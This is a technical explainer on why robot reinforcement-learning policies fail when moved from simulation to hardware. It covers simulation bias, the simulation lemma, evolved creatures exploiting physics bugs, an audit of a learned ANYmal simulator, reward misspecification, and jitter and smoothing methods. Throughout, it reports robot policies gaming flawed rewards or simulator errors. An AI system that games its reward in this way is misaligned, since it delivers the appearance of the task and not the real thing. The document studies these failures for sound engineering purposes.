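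A policy exploits a simulator error only if the error made its behaviour score better than the alternatives during training. A failure on the robot is not enough to show this. If a technician mounts the tilt sensor at the wrong angle, every policy will lean, including those that gained nothing from the simulator's perfect sensor. The Khepera network that turned exactly ninety degrees at every corner did exploit an error, because driving without using sensors scores well only where turns are perfectly repeatable. The robot arm policies that turned a peg by pushing it against the back of the hole probably did too.

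### Why the search finds errors

Choosing the behaviour with the highest simulated score also tends to select one whose score is too high. Suppose engineers compare 1,000 equally good gaits, or patterns of leg movement, and each gait's score includes a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gait with the highest score is the one with the largest error, so on average it looks about 3.2 points better than it is. The average overestimate is about 1.5 points with 10 gaits and 4.9 with a million, so a longer search makes it worse.

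Real gaits differ in quality, so the search selects partly for quality. If true quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 across the 1,000 gaits, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the best score is about 4.6 above average. On average, half of that margin is true quality and half is error.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version of this result for simulators whose physical parameters, such as mass and friction, come from a random draw. They call the overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*:

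$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\xi$ the physical parameters, $J$ the return, and $\hat J_n$ the average return over $n$ randomly drawn simulators. The first term is how well the best policy seems to do in the simulators that trained it. The second is the best that any policy can really do across the whole range of physical parameters. The difference can't be negative because, in any draw, the winning policy scores at least as high as the truly best policy, whose score matches its true return on average.

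One illustration is a person in a catapult who wants to be thrown as low as possible but doesn't know whether the planet is Mars or Venus. The person can choose only how far to extend the spring. Suppose, for example, that the planets are equally likely and the height is $(\theta - x)^2$, where $\theta$ is the extension and $x$ is 0 on Mars and 1 on Venus. An extension of 0.5 gives a height of 0.25 on either planet. Someone who trains on a single randomly chosen planet will set $\theta$ to that planet's $x$ and predict a height of zero. On a newly drawn planet, the average height will then be 0.5, twice what an extension of 0.5 would give.

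Muratore and colleagues show that the bias shrinks on average as training includes more simulators. Their result assumes that the real robot's parameters come from the same range as the simulated ones, so it doesn't cover errors that all the simulators share, such as a contact model that lets feet sink into the floor.

Shared errors are also easier for reinforcement learning to find than the random errors in the gait example. A fixed error increases the reward every time the policy encounters it, so running more episodes does not average it away. The algorithm is also not limited to a fixed list of gaits. If a small twitch brings a little extra reward, training makes the twitch more likely, and later updates can enlarge it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score well in simulation purely by exploiting such inaccuracies, and that running them can endanger the robot and people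 nearby.

One response is to narrow the range of motions that training explores. In *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019) gave a policy for the small four-legged robot Minitaur a ready-made leg motion to adjust. They also pushed the simulated robot at random during training. The trained policies usually kept the general character of the original motion. All the slow-walking policies they tried on the real Minitaur worked, although its feet sometimes slipped at higher speeds.

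### How much damage a small error can do

Even a very accurate simulator can overestimate a policy substantially, because errors accumulate over many steps. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, puts a limit on this. It compares the value of one policy, meaning its expected discounted reward, in two environments that share the same states, actions and discount factor $\gamma$, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states, and $\varepsilon_R$ the largest error in the reward for a step. Then

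$$|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy's value can be at most 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If the simulator is wrong about 0.001 of the probability at each step and the rewards are exact, the error in that value is at most 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01² = 9.9. A policy with a simulated value of 100 could therefore be worth about 90 on the robot. An error of 0.001 in the reward would add at most 0.1, because each reward error affects only its own step, whereas a wrong next state can change every later reward.

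Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the smallest limit that holds under these assumptions:

$$|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For the same numbers this gives 9.0. The improvement matters more when the simulator is less accurate. At an error of 0.01 per step, the original lemma gives a limit of 99, which barely constrains a value between 0 and 100, while the new limit is about 50.

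Lobel and Parr prove that their limit is exact with a two-state example, which is easy to adapt to a robot. In the simulator, the robot walks forever and earns 1 at every step. In reality, it has a 0.001 chance of falling at each step and earns nothing after a fall. At 50 steps per second, it falls after 20 seconds on average. The simulated value is 100 and the real one is 91. Discounting partly hides this problem, because most of the value comes from the first few seconds.

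A shorter horizon makes the policy's value less sensitive to errors. Seo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 for walking, which makes the highest possible value 33. The same error of 0.001 can then change the value by only about 1, or 3 percent instead of 9.

The assumption that $\varepsilon$ limits the error in *every* state is weak, because engineers can check a simulator only against motions they have recorded, and most recordings show a robot moving normally. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents *simulation lemma II*, which drops this assumption. It uses the simulator's average error on the recorded data and adds a second term for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the recordings. Accuracy on the recorded data therefore guarantees less as the policy changes more.

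Early in training, the policy moves almost at random and enters states that nobody recorded. Where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour, the reward is high, so training is likely to lead back there. Suppose the simulator's error is 0.001 during recorded walking but 0.05 in the states where the trained policy ends up, and every error is a fall that the simulator failed to predict. The robot then falls after 0.4 seconds on average, and the policy's real value is 17 instead of 100. Checking the simulator against the recordings would still give an error of 0.001.

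The lemma is also a poor fit for simulators that predict a single next state, because it counts a prediction a millimetre off as completely wrong, the same as one a metre off. Lobel and Parr mention other results that measure how far off a prediction is and suit such simulators better. The calculation is therefore most useful as a warning about small chances of large failures.

The lemma also does not protect against reward misspecification. A reward function that favours the wrong behaviour is the same in both environments, so it contributes nothing to $\varepsilon_R$. The robot can therefore do something nobody wanted even when the simulator is perfect and the limit is zero.

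### Falling towers and twitching swimmers

Some of the clearest examples are older than today's walking robots. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who bred programs, virtual creatures and robot controllers by artificial selection. A score called fitness decides which candidates reproduce, so it plays the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning. Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such behaviour can happen but not how often it does.

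In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. For movement on land, he scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like crawling, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. This was reward misspecification, because a real tower would also move quickly while falling. Sims corrected this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

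His swimming creatures exploited the simulator. It used Euler's method, which moves each body part at its current speed for a whole time slice and then updates the speed. This worked well for ordinary motion, but creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from the calculation and shot through the water. A part swinging on a spring shows the effect. With slices of $h$ seconds and $f$ swings per second, Euler's method multiplies the energy by

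$$1 + (2\pi f h)^2$$

in every slice. If a slice lasts a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once per second gains 4 percent in a second. A part that swings ten times per second ends with about 50 times the energy it started with. Updating the speed first and then moving the part at its new speed, as the DART engine does, avoids this steady gain.

Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar problem with soft virtual robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so large that their lowest cells passed into the ground before the simulator detected a contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out, which added energy that made the creatures vibrate across the floor. With a contact stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, pushing out a cell that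 is one millimetre deep releases 0.05 joules, enough to throw a 100-gram body five centimetres upwards. A real body would first have to supply that energy by pressing into the ground.

Correcting a flawed scoring rule can create new problems. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then scored them on the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air instead of jumping. Its score was nearly ten times as high as before.

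| Case | What earned the high score | What was at fault | Hardware involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims, land creatures | Falling over | Score | No |
| Sims, swimmers | Twitching small parts | Euler's method | No |
| Sims, jumpers | Knocking two corners of the body together | Collision code | No |
| Cheney, soft robots | Vibrating through the floor | Time step | No |
| Krcah, jumpers | Being tall, then toppling | Score | No |
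| Cully, six-legged robot | Walking upside down on its elbows | Neither | A real robot existed, but the elbow gait appeared in simulation |
| Watson and Ficici, light-seeking robots | Spinning or reversing towards the light | Neither | Yes |

The last two rows show why odd behaviour isn't always a fault. Antoine Cully's team asked for the fastest gait at every level of foot contact, including none. They thought walking without using the feet was impossible, but the simulated robot flipped over and walked that way. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici expected their small wheeled robots to steer smoothly towards a lamp. Many spun towards it instead, which worked better at high speed and left the robots stuck in corners less often.

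### The simulator that almost never predicted a fall

Sims could see his creatures twitching, but it is harder to see when a policy has benefited from a fall that the simulator failed to predict. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured this directly in the Robotic World Model, a neural network that replaces a physics engine. The network takes the last 32 states and joint commands of an ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and predicts the next state. It then uses its own predictions as input, so a policy can train entirely on predicted motion. According to its developers, a later version produced policies that transferred to hardware.

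The developers released one trained network and a recording of 10,000 time steps, or 200 seconds of simulated walking. In the recording, the robot trots throughout, follows about twenty speed commands, and never falls. Singh rebuilt the network from the published code and confirmed that its outputs matched the original's exactly. Singh then trained new copies on the recording and trained policies inside them. To test whether the policies could really walk, Singh built a model of the robot in the MuJoCo physics engine. The developers' own policy walked there with only one fall in 80 episodes, which suggests that the test was reasonable.

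Policies from three of the rebuilt networks fell in all 80 test episodes. Inside the networks that trained them, at most one of 512 episodes had ended in a fall. The networks also predicted higher returns for these policies (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than the original network predicted for its own policy (2.07), which fell in only 10 percent of its test episodes.

Singh traced the problem to the recording, which contained no falls from which the networks could learn what leads to one. When Singh gave the rebuilt networks the true history just before real falls, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases. Training therefore barely penalised the policies for unstable motion. The policies also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from anything in the recording as the developers' policy did. The simulation lemma excludes this situation by assuming a small error everywhere.

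Singh tried to fix this with more data, generating 6 million time steps in MuJoCo and training new networks from scratch. A quarter of the steps came from earlier policies, many of which fell. One new network predicted the MuJoCo robot's next state more accurately than the original network, with an error of 0.101 against 0.122, but policies trained in it still did not walk. Another was trained for twice as long and was more accurate than the original at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Singh did not train policies in that network, but ran the developers' policy in it. The policy fell in 39 percent of the predicted episodes, though it never fell in the original network.

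Singh acknowledges two other flaws in these networks. They gave too little weight to body tilt and vertical speed, and they were trained on only a tenth to a fifth of the data. They therefore can't show that data with falls is useless. Singh's final experiment avoided both flaws by training the original network slightly further on MuJoCo data. This produced 18 modified copies, and Singh trained two or three policies in each.

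Singh scored the policies by how closely they followed the commanded speed and turning rate. A perfect policy would score 1, the developers' policy scored 0.942, and standing still scored 0.069. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

| Further training | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 updates | 4 | 1 |
| 20 or 80 updates | 8 | 8 |
| 80 updates at a tenth of the learning rate | 2 | 0 |
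| 160 or 320 updates at a tenth of the learning rate | 4 | 4 |

All 18 copies predicted the walking robot better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them failed. The three copies with the smallest error at one step all failed, as did the three with the smallest error at eight steps. Only two copies improved on the original at 100 steps, so the gain in accuracy was mostly limited to short predictions. Even accurate predictions of the robot walking under the developers' policy are weak evidence of accuracy in the strange states that a new policy reaches during training.

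Singh doesn't know why the more accurate copies gave worse policies. Singh's planned main statistical tests did not settle which measure of accuracy predicts walking. The missing falls convincingly explain the first three failures, because the predicted and actual falls of the same policies differ sharply. The 13 later failures need a further explanation, since the original network also missed most falls and still produced policies that walked.

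The audit has serious limits. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, and no other group has reproduced it. It covers one robot with one gait on flat ground and involves no hardware. The 80 falls happened in a second simulator, which Singh built by hand. The training runs were short, and even the best policies in the first full comparison fell in 31 to 45 percent of their episodes. Still, the comparison is a fair test of exploitation, because Singh ran the same policies both in the simulator they were trained in and under physics they had not been trained on.

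### When the reward is at fault

Singh's audit also contains a case of reward misspecification. To keep policies close to familiar states, the training code subtracts a penalty from the reward when the network's five predictions disagree. In the network trained on 6 million steps, they disagreed so much that the penalty exceeded any reward the policy could get by walking. The policy learned to end each episode immediately, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. The T1's reward cannot fall below zero, which guards against this.

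With legged robots, a more familiar result is that the robot stands still. The three-part reward from the T1 example shows how this can happen with perfect physics. Suppose walking means leaning by 0.1 radian, which costs 0.05, and shifting all twelve targets by 0.1 radian per step, which costs 0.12. A robot that walks at the right speed then earns 0.83. Standing upright costs nothing, so its reward depends only on the speed term:

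| Commanded speed | Walking at that speed | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.83 | 0.85 |

For the slower command, standing still is the best policy. For the faster one, walking is much better, but training may never reach it. If a robot that has learned to stand tries shuffling at 0.05 metres per second, it receives 0.44 for its speed and loses the same 0.17 in penalties. That leaves 0.27, less than the 0.37 it received for standing. Because small changes lower the reward, the algorithm can get stuck at standing, which is a local optimum.

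*SHOES* (2026), a method for adapting legged robots to changes in their hardware, first trains an ordinary walking policy, then freezes it and trains an adaptation on top. The first stage uses several shaping rewards, which encourage a particular style of movement. When the second stage kept these rewards, the policy collapsed into standing still or walking very cautiously. *SHOES* corrected this by setting all of their weights to zero in the second stage, since the frozen policy already had the desired style.

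One of these shaping terms can reward a robot for standing still. It gives up to 0.5 for following a trotting rhythm, in which each foot should be on the ground for 56 percent of the cycle. If a robot ignores a command to walk and keeps all four feet down, each foot is in the right state 56 percent of the time, so the robot still receives 0.28. *SHOES* doesn't identify which term caused the collapse, but this one may have contributed.

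*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes reward terms that favoured standing still. A four-legged robot had to place its feet on chosen targets. To stop it from stepping off them immediately, the designers rewarded it for keeping its feet on earlier targets, and they penalised slipping feet and abrupt commands. A robot that never moved would collect the full reward for staying and avoid both penalties, so the designers added a reward for starting the swing phase, the part of the stride in which a foot is in the air.

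Standing still is partly a side effect of correcting other faults. Designers add penalties for dragging, scraping and stamping, and a motionless robot avoids nearly all of them. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes several such corrections for a four-legged robot. In earlier attempts, its lower legs scraped the ground when it walked backwards, so the designers penalised contact between the ground and the thighs or calves. Some policies drove a joint to its limit for a single time step, and a large penalty stopped that. To make the robot lift its feet properly, the designers gave large weights to foot height and time in the air. Another term limits the force on the feet to soften the steps and reduce the risk of damage.

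*Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) uses similar reward terms for a two-legged robot. It penalises contact forces above a threshold to protect the gearboxes, and keeps the hips and knees near a normal posture to prevent aggressive or dangerous motions. These precautions don't show that the robot had stamped or adopted an odd posture without them. A weak penalty on abrupt commands can also allow jitter, although hardware can cause it too.

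There is less evidence for these cases than for Singh's falls. The designers mention the faults in a sentence or two while explaining their rewards, and mostly don't say how often the faults occurred or whether they appeared on a real robot. The mechanism is still easy to verify, because anyone can add up the reward terms and see that the unwanted behaviour earns more. That result doesn't depend on a simulator error, so a more accurate physics simulation would not change it.

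### A case that fits both descriptions

In *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control*, Kim, Acosta and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to choose footsteps for Cassie, a two-legged robot, using a map of the ground from a depth camera. Without a penalty for hitting the terrain, the policy learned to probe a step with Cassie's toe before climbing it. This worked in simulation but caused failures on the real robot.

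The reward was incomplete because it did not penalise the collision. The simulator must also have understated the effects of the collision, or the probing would have failed there and training would have discouraged it. The same behaviour can therefore count as reward misspecification or simulator exploitation, depending on which part the engineers choose to correct.

Kim and colleagues corrected the reward. Their six positive terms add up to at most 1.5 per step, and they set the collision penalty to 1.5, so one collision cancels all the reward the robot could get in that step. They set the same penalty for placing a foot near the edge of a stair, because the robot often slipped without this penalty.

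The penalty suppressed the toe-probing, but this doesn't prove that the reward originally caused it. A large enough penalty will suppress almost any behaviour, including one that depends on false physics. To find out how much the simulator contributed, Kim and colleagues would have to make its contacts more realistic, leave the penalty out, and train again. If the probing disappeared, better physics would have been enough to prevent it. If it remained and now worked on the real Cassie, the only remaining question would be whether the behaviour was acceptable.

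## Which faults appear only when the policy runs on hardware?

Cassie's toe-probing failed because a real collision was harsher than a simulated one, but a policy can also wreck a real machine without a collision, by sending commands that do no harm in simulation. Xu and Tran (2026) describe a case in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, using a pendulum hinged to a small motorised cart. In simulation, their policy successfully swung the pendulum upright by driving the cart back and forth. On the real cart, it changed the motor voltage from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in a fiftieth of a second. The cart slipped, and after about two seconds a plastic wheel broke. When Xu and Tran added moderate noise to the simulated states and commands, the same violent switching appeared in simulation too.

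Smaller, more regular reversals of this kind are called jitter, which is probably the most familiar hardware fault. Overshoot, drift and falls at the motors' torque limit have different causes but can be hard to tell apart on video.

### How a robot starts to shake

Training favours abrupt commands because they act sooner, often carry only a small penalty, and cause no wear in the simulator. Xu and Tran's reward subtracts 10 points per time step when a pendulum hangs straight down, but only 1 for applying the full 10 volts. It has no penalty for changing the voltage, so jumping from −10 volts to 10 is penalised no more than holding 10.

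The random noise that the algorithm adds to commands while exploring makes this worse. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 radian to each joint target 30 times a second. They argue that when fast fluctuations happen to earn a high reward, training builds them into the policy.

Training often produces a policy whose output changes a lot when its input changes a little. If the policy shifts a joint's target by 0.5 radian for each radian per second of measured joint speed, a measurement error of 0.05 radian per second moves the target by 0.025 radian. With a stiffness of 60 newton-metres per radian, the joint controller then applies 1.5 newton-metres of torque. This torque moves the joint, and the sensor measures that motion at the next step.

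Noise alone would only make the joint tremble irregularly. A sustained oscillation needs feedback that arrives late. Take a simplified joint and a policy that answers a displacement $q$ by shifting the target $g$ times as far in the opposite direction. If the response arrives $d$ seconds late, the shift adds a torque of

$$-k_p\,g\,q(t-d) \;\approx\; -k_p\,g\,q \;+\; k_p\,g\,d\,\dot q$$

The first part pulls the joint back, as it should. The second pushes the joint in the direction it is already moving, which reduces the damping to $k_d - k_p g d$. With a stiffness of 25, a damping of 0.6 and $g = 2$, a delay of 5 milliseconds leaves a damping of 0.35, and any disturbance dies out. A delay of 20 milliseconds leaves −0.4, so each swing is larger than the last. The swings stop growing only when the policy's output no longer rises in proportion to them, for example because software limits the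 joint targets. The joint then keeps shaking at a constant amplitude.

The approximation is good for short delays. For a joint with an inertia of 0.05 kg·m² and the 20-millisecond delay, it gives shaking from $g = 1.2$. The full equation gives about 1.3, with five swings per second. The same policy can therefore be steady in a simulator with too little delay and shake on the robot.

### Stiffness, damping and how often the policy acts

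The calculation suggests that the joint controller's gains matter as much as the policy does. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, tested this on a real Franka Research 3, a robot arm with seven joints. They tried 49 combinations of stiffness and damping, which are easiest to compare through the damping ratio:

$$\zeta = \frac{k_d}{2\sqrt{I\,k_p}}$$

Here $I$ is the inertia the joint has to move. When the ratio is below 1, the joint swings past its target before settling. When it is above 1, the joint is *overdamped* and approaches the target slowly without passing it.

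For each combination, the team first recorded the arm following a slow wave of at most 0.1 radian and adjusted the simulator until the simulated arm's motion matched the recording. They then trained policies in that simulator to reach given joint angles or hand positions, and ran them on the real arm 30 times per combination without further training. The policy acted 50 times a second. They measured failure as the squared difference between the simulated and real joint angles and speeds, with both arms starting from the same position.

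Stiff, overdamped gains gave the best match between simulator and arm on the slow wave, with an error more than ten times lower than with other gains, but they also gave the worst transfer. For reaching joint angles, the average error was 0.043 with stiff, overdamped gains and 0.010 with the rest. Varying the simulator's parameters by up to 10 percent during training did not help, as the errors were then 0.060 and 0.018. For reaching hand positions, they were 0.198 and 0.123. The usual failure was a fast oscillation.

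High joint stiffness may explain why the best-fitting simulator produces the worst policy. A stiff joint follows a slow command closely almost regardless of its friction. Friction that can stop a joint 3.4 degrees short of its target at a stiffness of 25 stops it only 0.14 degrees short at 600. The simulator therefore fits well partly because the test motion no longer reveals the friction. When a policy controls the arm, the same stiffness turns small position errors into large torques. An unexpected 0.01 radian produces 6 newton-metres at a stiffness of 600, compared with 0.25 at 25. Bronars and colleagues suggest that this pushes the arm into states the policy never met in simulation, where the policy reacts badly and pushes the arm further away.

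They did not test that explanation separately, but one observation supports it. The joint controller was stable when it received smooth commands, and the shaking appeared only when the policy closed the loop.

The role of damping is less clear. For a policy whose errors are pure random noise, Bronars and colleagues prove that the variance of the joint's position error is proportional to $k_p/k_d$, so more damping should reduce it. On the arm, the error rose with damping as well as with stiffness in all three comparisons. Random errors passing through the joint controller therefore can't fully explain the results.

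Two differences between the simulator and the arm may also have put stiff gains at a disadvantage. The simulator computed its physics 100 times a second, while the arm's joint controller ran 1,000 times a second. The arm also limited how fast torque could change, to about 20 newton-metres within one policy step, and training allowed policies to exceed that limit in up to a fifth of cases. A stiff controller reaches such a limit more often. The reported p-values also deserve some caution, because they go down to 10⁻³⁶ and no rank test on 49 settings could produce values that small. The test must have counted repeated runs of one policy as independent. The direction of the result is still the same in every comparison.

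Sending commands less often reduced the shaking. Bronars and colleagues trained new policies for four command rates and counted a run as jitter if any joint's speed still varied by more than 0.04 radian per second in the last two seconds. Across all gain settings, 21.8 percent of runs jittered at 100 commands per second and 5.0 percent at 10, with the sharpest drop between 50 and 20. The exact threshold matters little, because joint speed typically varied by 0.001 radian per second in settled runs and 0.675 in shaking ones. At ten swings per second, a variation of 0.675 corresponds to a joint moving less than one degree either way, enough to shake a hand 0.8 metres away by more than a centimetre.

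A longer interval between commands gives the joint time to settle, and a few milliseconds of delay that the simulator left out take up a smaller part of each step. An arm reaching through free air can wait that long, but a balancing robot often can't. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.6 metres above the ground, then once it starts to fall, its lean grows by about 8 percent in 20 milliseconds and by 50 percent in 100.

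Softer gains in the joint controllers do less harm than one might expect, because the policy can compensate for them. Bronars and colleagues trained one policy with soft gains to hold a position against pushes, and another with gains 32 times stiffer to yield. The first resisted pushes about five times as strongly as the second. One therefore can't infer much about a robot's gains from seeing it stand firm.

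### Making the policy smoother

Gains reduce the effect of an over-sensitive policy, but designers can also train a less sensitive one. The usual method, used in the T1's reward, is a penalty on the squared change between successive commands. Its weakness is that the algorithm has to learn by trial and error that smoother commands bring more reward, and the designer has to find a penalty weight that suits the task.

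Xie and colleagues instead add a term directly to the training loss, the quantity that the algorithm minimizes when it adjusts the network. This *action Jacobian penalty* is the sum of the squares of all the derivatives

$$\lVert J\rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j}\right)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the command to joint $i$ and $s_j$ is one of the measurements of the robot's state. Each derivative says how far a command moves when one measurement changes slightly. Xie and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated human figure by measuring how much of the commands' energy lay above 10 cycles per second, roughly the limit for human movement.

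| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| Reward penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Reward penalty, weight 1 | 1.5% | Not learned | 0.5% |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Jacobian penalty, linear policy | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Lipschitz-constrained policy | 9.5% | 33.5% | 21.0% |

The heavy reward penalty worked very well for walking and footwork, but it stopped the figure from learning the backflip at all, since a backflip requires abrupt commands. The Jacobian penalty used the same weight throughout. With an ordinary network, however, it needed almost twice as many rounds of training, each about 1.5 times as long, so training took nearly three times as long overall. The linear policy avoids this slowdown because its network outputs a matrix of derivatives for each moment of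 the reference motion. Multiplying that matrix by the robot's state gives the command, so the penalty takes almost no extra computation. The method only suits robots that follow a given motion. Xie and colleagues also ran linear policies on a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, which hopped while swinging the arm, but this demonstration included no measurements of smoothness.

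The method in the last row of the table limits only part of the Jacobian, the sensitivity in whatever direction the random exploration takes. It did worse here than no smoothing on two of the three motions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Xie and colleagues gave it the weight they had chosen for their own penalty. They acknowledge that the method has worked for walking robots.

*CAPS*, an older loss, penalises differences between the policy's outputs at successive steps and for similar inputs. A later variant, *Grad-CAPS*, penalises changes in the rate of change, so it discourages jitter but allows fast, steady movement. For example, if one joint target moves through 0, 1, 2 and another through 0, 1, 0, the squared changes add up to 2 in both cases, although the second target reverses. Grad-CAPS uses $(a_{t+1} - 2a_t + a_{t-1})^2$, which is 0 for the first sequence and 4 for the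 second.

In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these options on a simulated 80-kilogram XPENG humanoid that imitates recorded human movements. They tested it on general motions and on a harder set with squatting, reaching and lifting.

| Smoothing | Success, general motions | Success, harder motions | Average squared change in command | Share of energy at 8–25 cycles per second |
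|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 98.2% | 91.8% | 0.54 | 0.9% |
| None | 99.5% | 95.3% | 1.46 | 6.3% |
| CAPS | 98.8% | 93.3% | 0.85 | 1.1% |
| Grad-CAPS | 99.0% | 93.4% | 0.56 | 0.7% |

The policy with no smoothing had the highest success rates, which shows how little a simulator discourages jitter, but Jiang and colleagues consider it unfit for a real robot. Its commands contained more fast motion than the reward-penalty version's on 4,309 of 4,319 recordings, so a few difficult movements can't explain the difference. Grad-CAPS was about as smooth as the reward-penalty version and recovered part of the success rate lost with the penalties. These results all come from simulation, and the team has not yet published systematic hardware results.

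They also found that some policies swayed slowly, and that increasing the weight of either smoothing loss made no difference. At 50 commands per second, a sway of one cycle every two seconds changes the command very little per step. Its CAPS penalty is therefore about 350 times smaller than that of a jitter of the same size at ten cycles per second, and its Grad-CAPS penalty is over 100,000 times smaller.

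*L2C2*, short for locally Lipschitz continuous constraint, is designed to smooth the policy only where that does no harm. It compares the policy's outputs in two states no further apart than the robot moves in one time step, and penalises the difference relative to the distance between them. The policy should then respond similarly throughout a single step but can still respond quite differently in more distant states. Several humanoid systems, including the stand-up policy HoST, use a simplified version.

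Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found in simulation that the original L2C2 hardly smoothed anything, partly because it averaged the penalty over all the data, including states where the policy was already smooth. Their new version gives priority to the worst cases. They tested it on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, in ten trials of a fixed series of six commands: forwards, backwards, left, right and a turn each way. The robot moved its joints more smoothly, used less mechanical energy and landed more softly than it did under a policy that had only the usual smoothing rewards, with no significant loss in following the commands. The simplified L2C2 did worse at the end of training than it had halfway through.

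In a video, Kobayashi and Yamanaka then removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed. The ordinary policy fell, while the new one stayed upright. Their ten measured trials are better evidence than this single demonstration, but repeating one set of commands doesn't show how much the result varies between training runs.

In the two simulation studies, a reward penalty with the right weight made policies as smooth as any other method did, but finding that weight took trial and error, and the policies lost agility. These results support Kobayashi and Yamanaka's claim that reward penalties depend too much on the task, but not their claim that the penalties are rarely sufficient.

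#### Filtering the commands

A low-pass filter smooths the commands after the policy has produced them. Xu and Tran used the simplest kind, which moves the output a fixed fraction of the way to the new command at every step:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \frac{h}{\tau}\,(x_t - y_t)$$

Here $x$ is the policy's command, $y$ is what the motor receives, $h$ is the time step of 0.01 seconds, and $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds. Each step moves $y$ a thirtieth of the way to $x$, so when the command jumps from −10 to 10 volts, the motor voltage initially changes at 67 volts per second, compared with more than 750 for the unfiltered policy.

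Such a strong filter also adds lag, cutting a command that alternates once a second to less than half its size and delaying it by 62 degrees of phase. Adding the filter only after training would introduce the kind of lag that sustains an oscillation, so Xu and Tran also trained with it. Only one of the swing-up policies they then tried on the cart worked, and it typically took 15 to 40 seconds to bring the real pendulum near upright, compared with about 2 seconds in simulation. That policy's training had also varied three motor parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the filter's effect. A separate policy that only had to keep the pendulum balanced transferred without any filter and recovered from taps of up to 14 degrees.

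### Overshoot, drift and lost torque

After a sudden change of target, a joint with a damping ratio $\zeta$ below 1 overshoots by a fraction $e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$ of the distance it had to move. With a stiffness of 60, a damping of 3 and an inertia of 0.0375 kg·m², the ratio is 1 and the simulated joint stops on target. If the real joint has twice the inertia, perhaps because the robot is carrying something, it overshoots by 4 percent. With softer gains of 25 and 0.6, doubling the inertia raises the overshoot from 36 percent to 49 percent. A policy can learn to allow for the 36 percent, because it occurs in the simulator, but not for the additional 13 percentage points. Unlike jitter, overshoot dies away after a few swings.

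A constant sensor offset can make a robot drift as well as lean. Suppose its rotation sensor reads half a degree per second when the robot isn't turning. A policy that keeps the reading at zero will turn the robot at half a degree per second the other way. After a minute of walking at 0.5 metres per second, the robot has turned 30 degrees and is nearly 8 metres off its original line. A policy that receives no camera images or position measurements can't detect this. An operator with a joystick may correct the drift without thinking, in which case it doesn't show on video.

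If a robot's real torque limit is lower than the simulated one, the difference appears only when a movement needs more torque than the real motors can deliver. For example, a 30-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.6 metres above its ankles needs about 15 newton-metres of ankle torque to hold a lean of 5 degrees, and about 22 to hold 7 degrees. If the simulated ankles can deliver 24 newton-metres together and the real ones only 20, the two robots behave identically at 5 degrees, but at 7 degrees the simulated one holds and the real one falls. At the limit, the torque no longer responds to the joint target or the damping term, so the policy has in effect lost control of the joint, although its commands may look sensible.

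### Telling the causes apart

The most informative test is to run the robot without the policy. Engineers can record a smooth series of joint targets in simulation and send it to the robot. If the joints still shake, the fault lies in the motors or the joint controllers. If they move smoothly, as the Franka arm's did, the shaking depends on the policy's reactions. A walking robot has to hang from a frame during this test because fixed commands can't keep it balanced, so its legs carry no weight.

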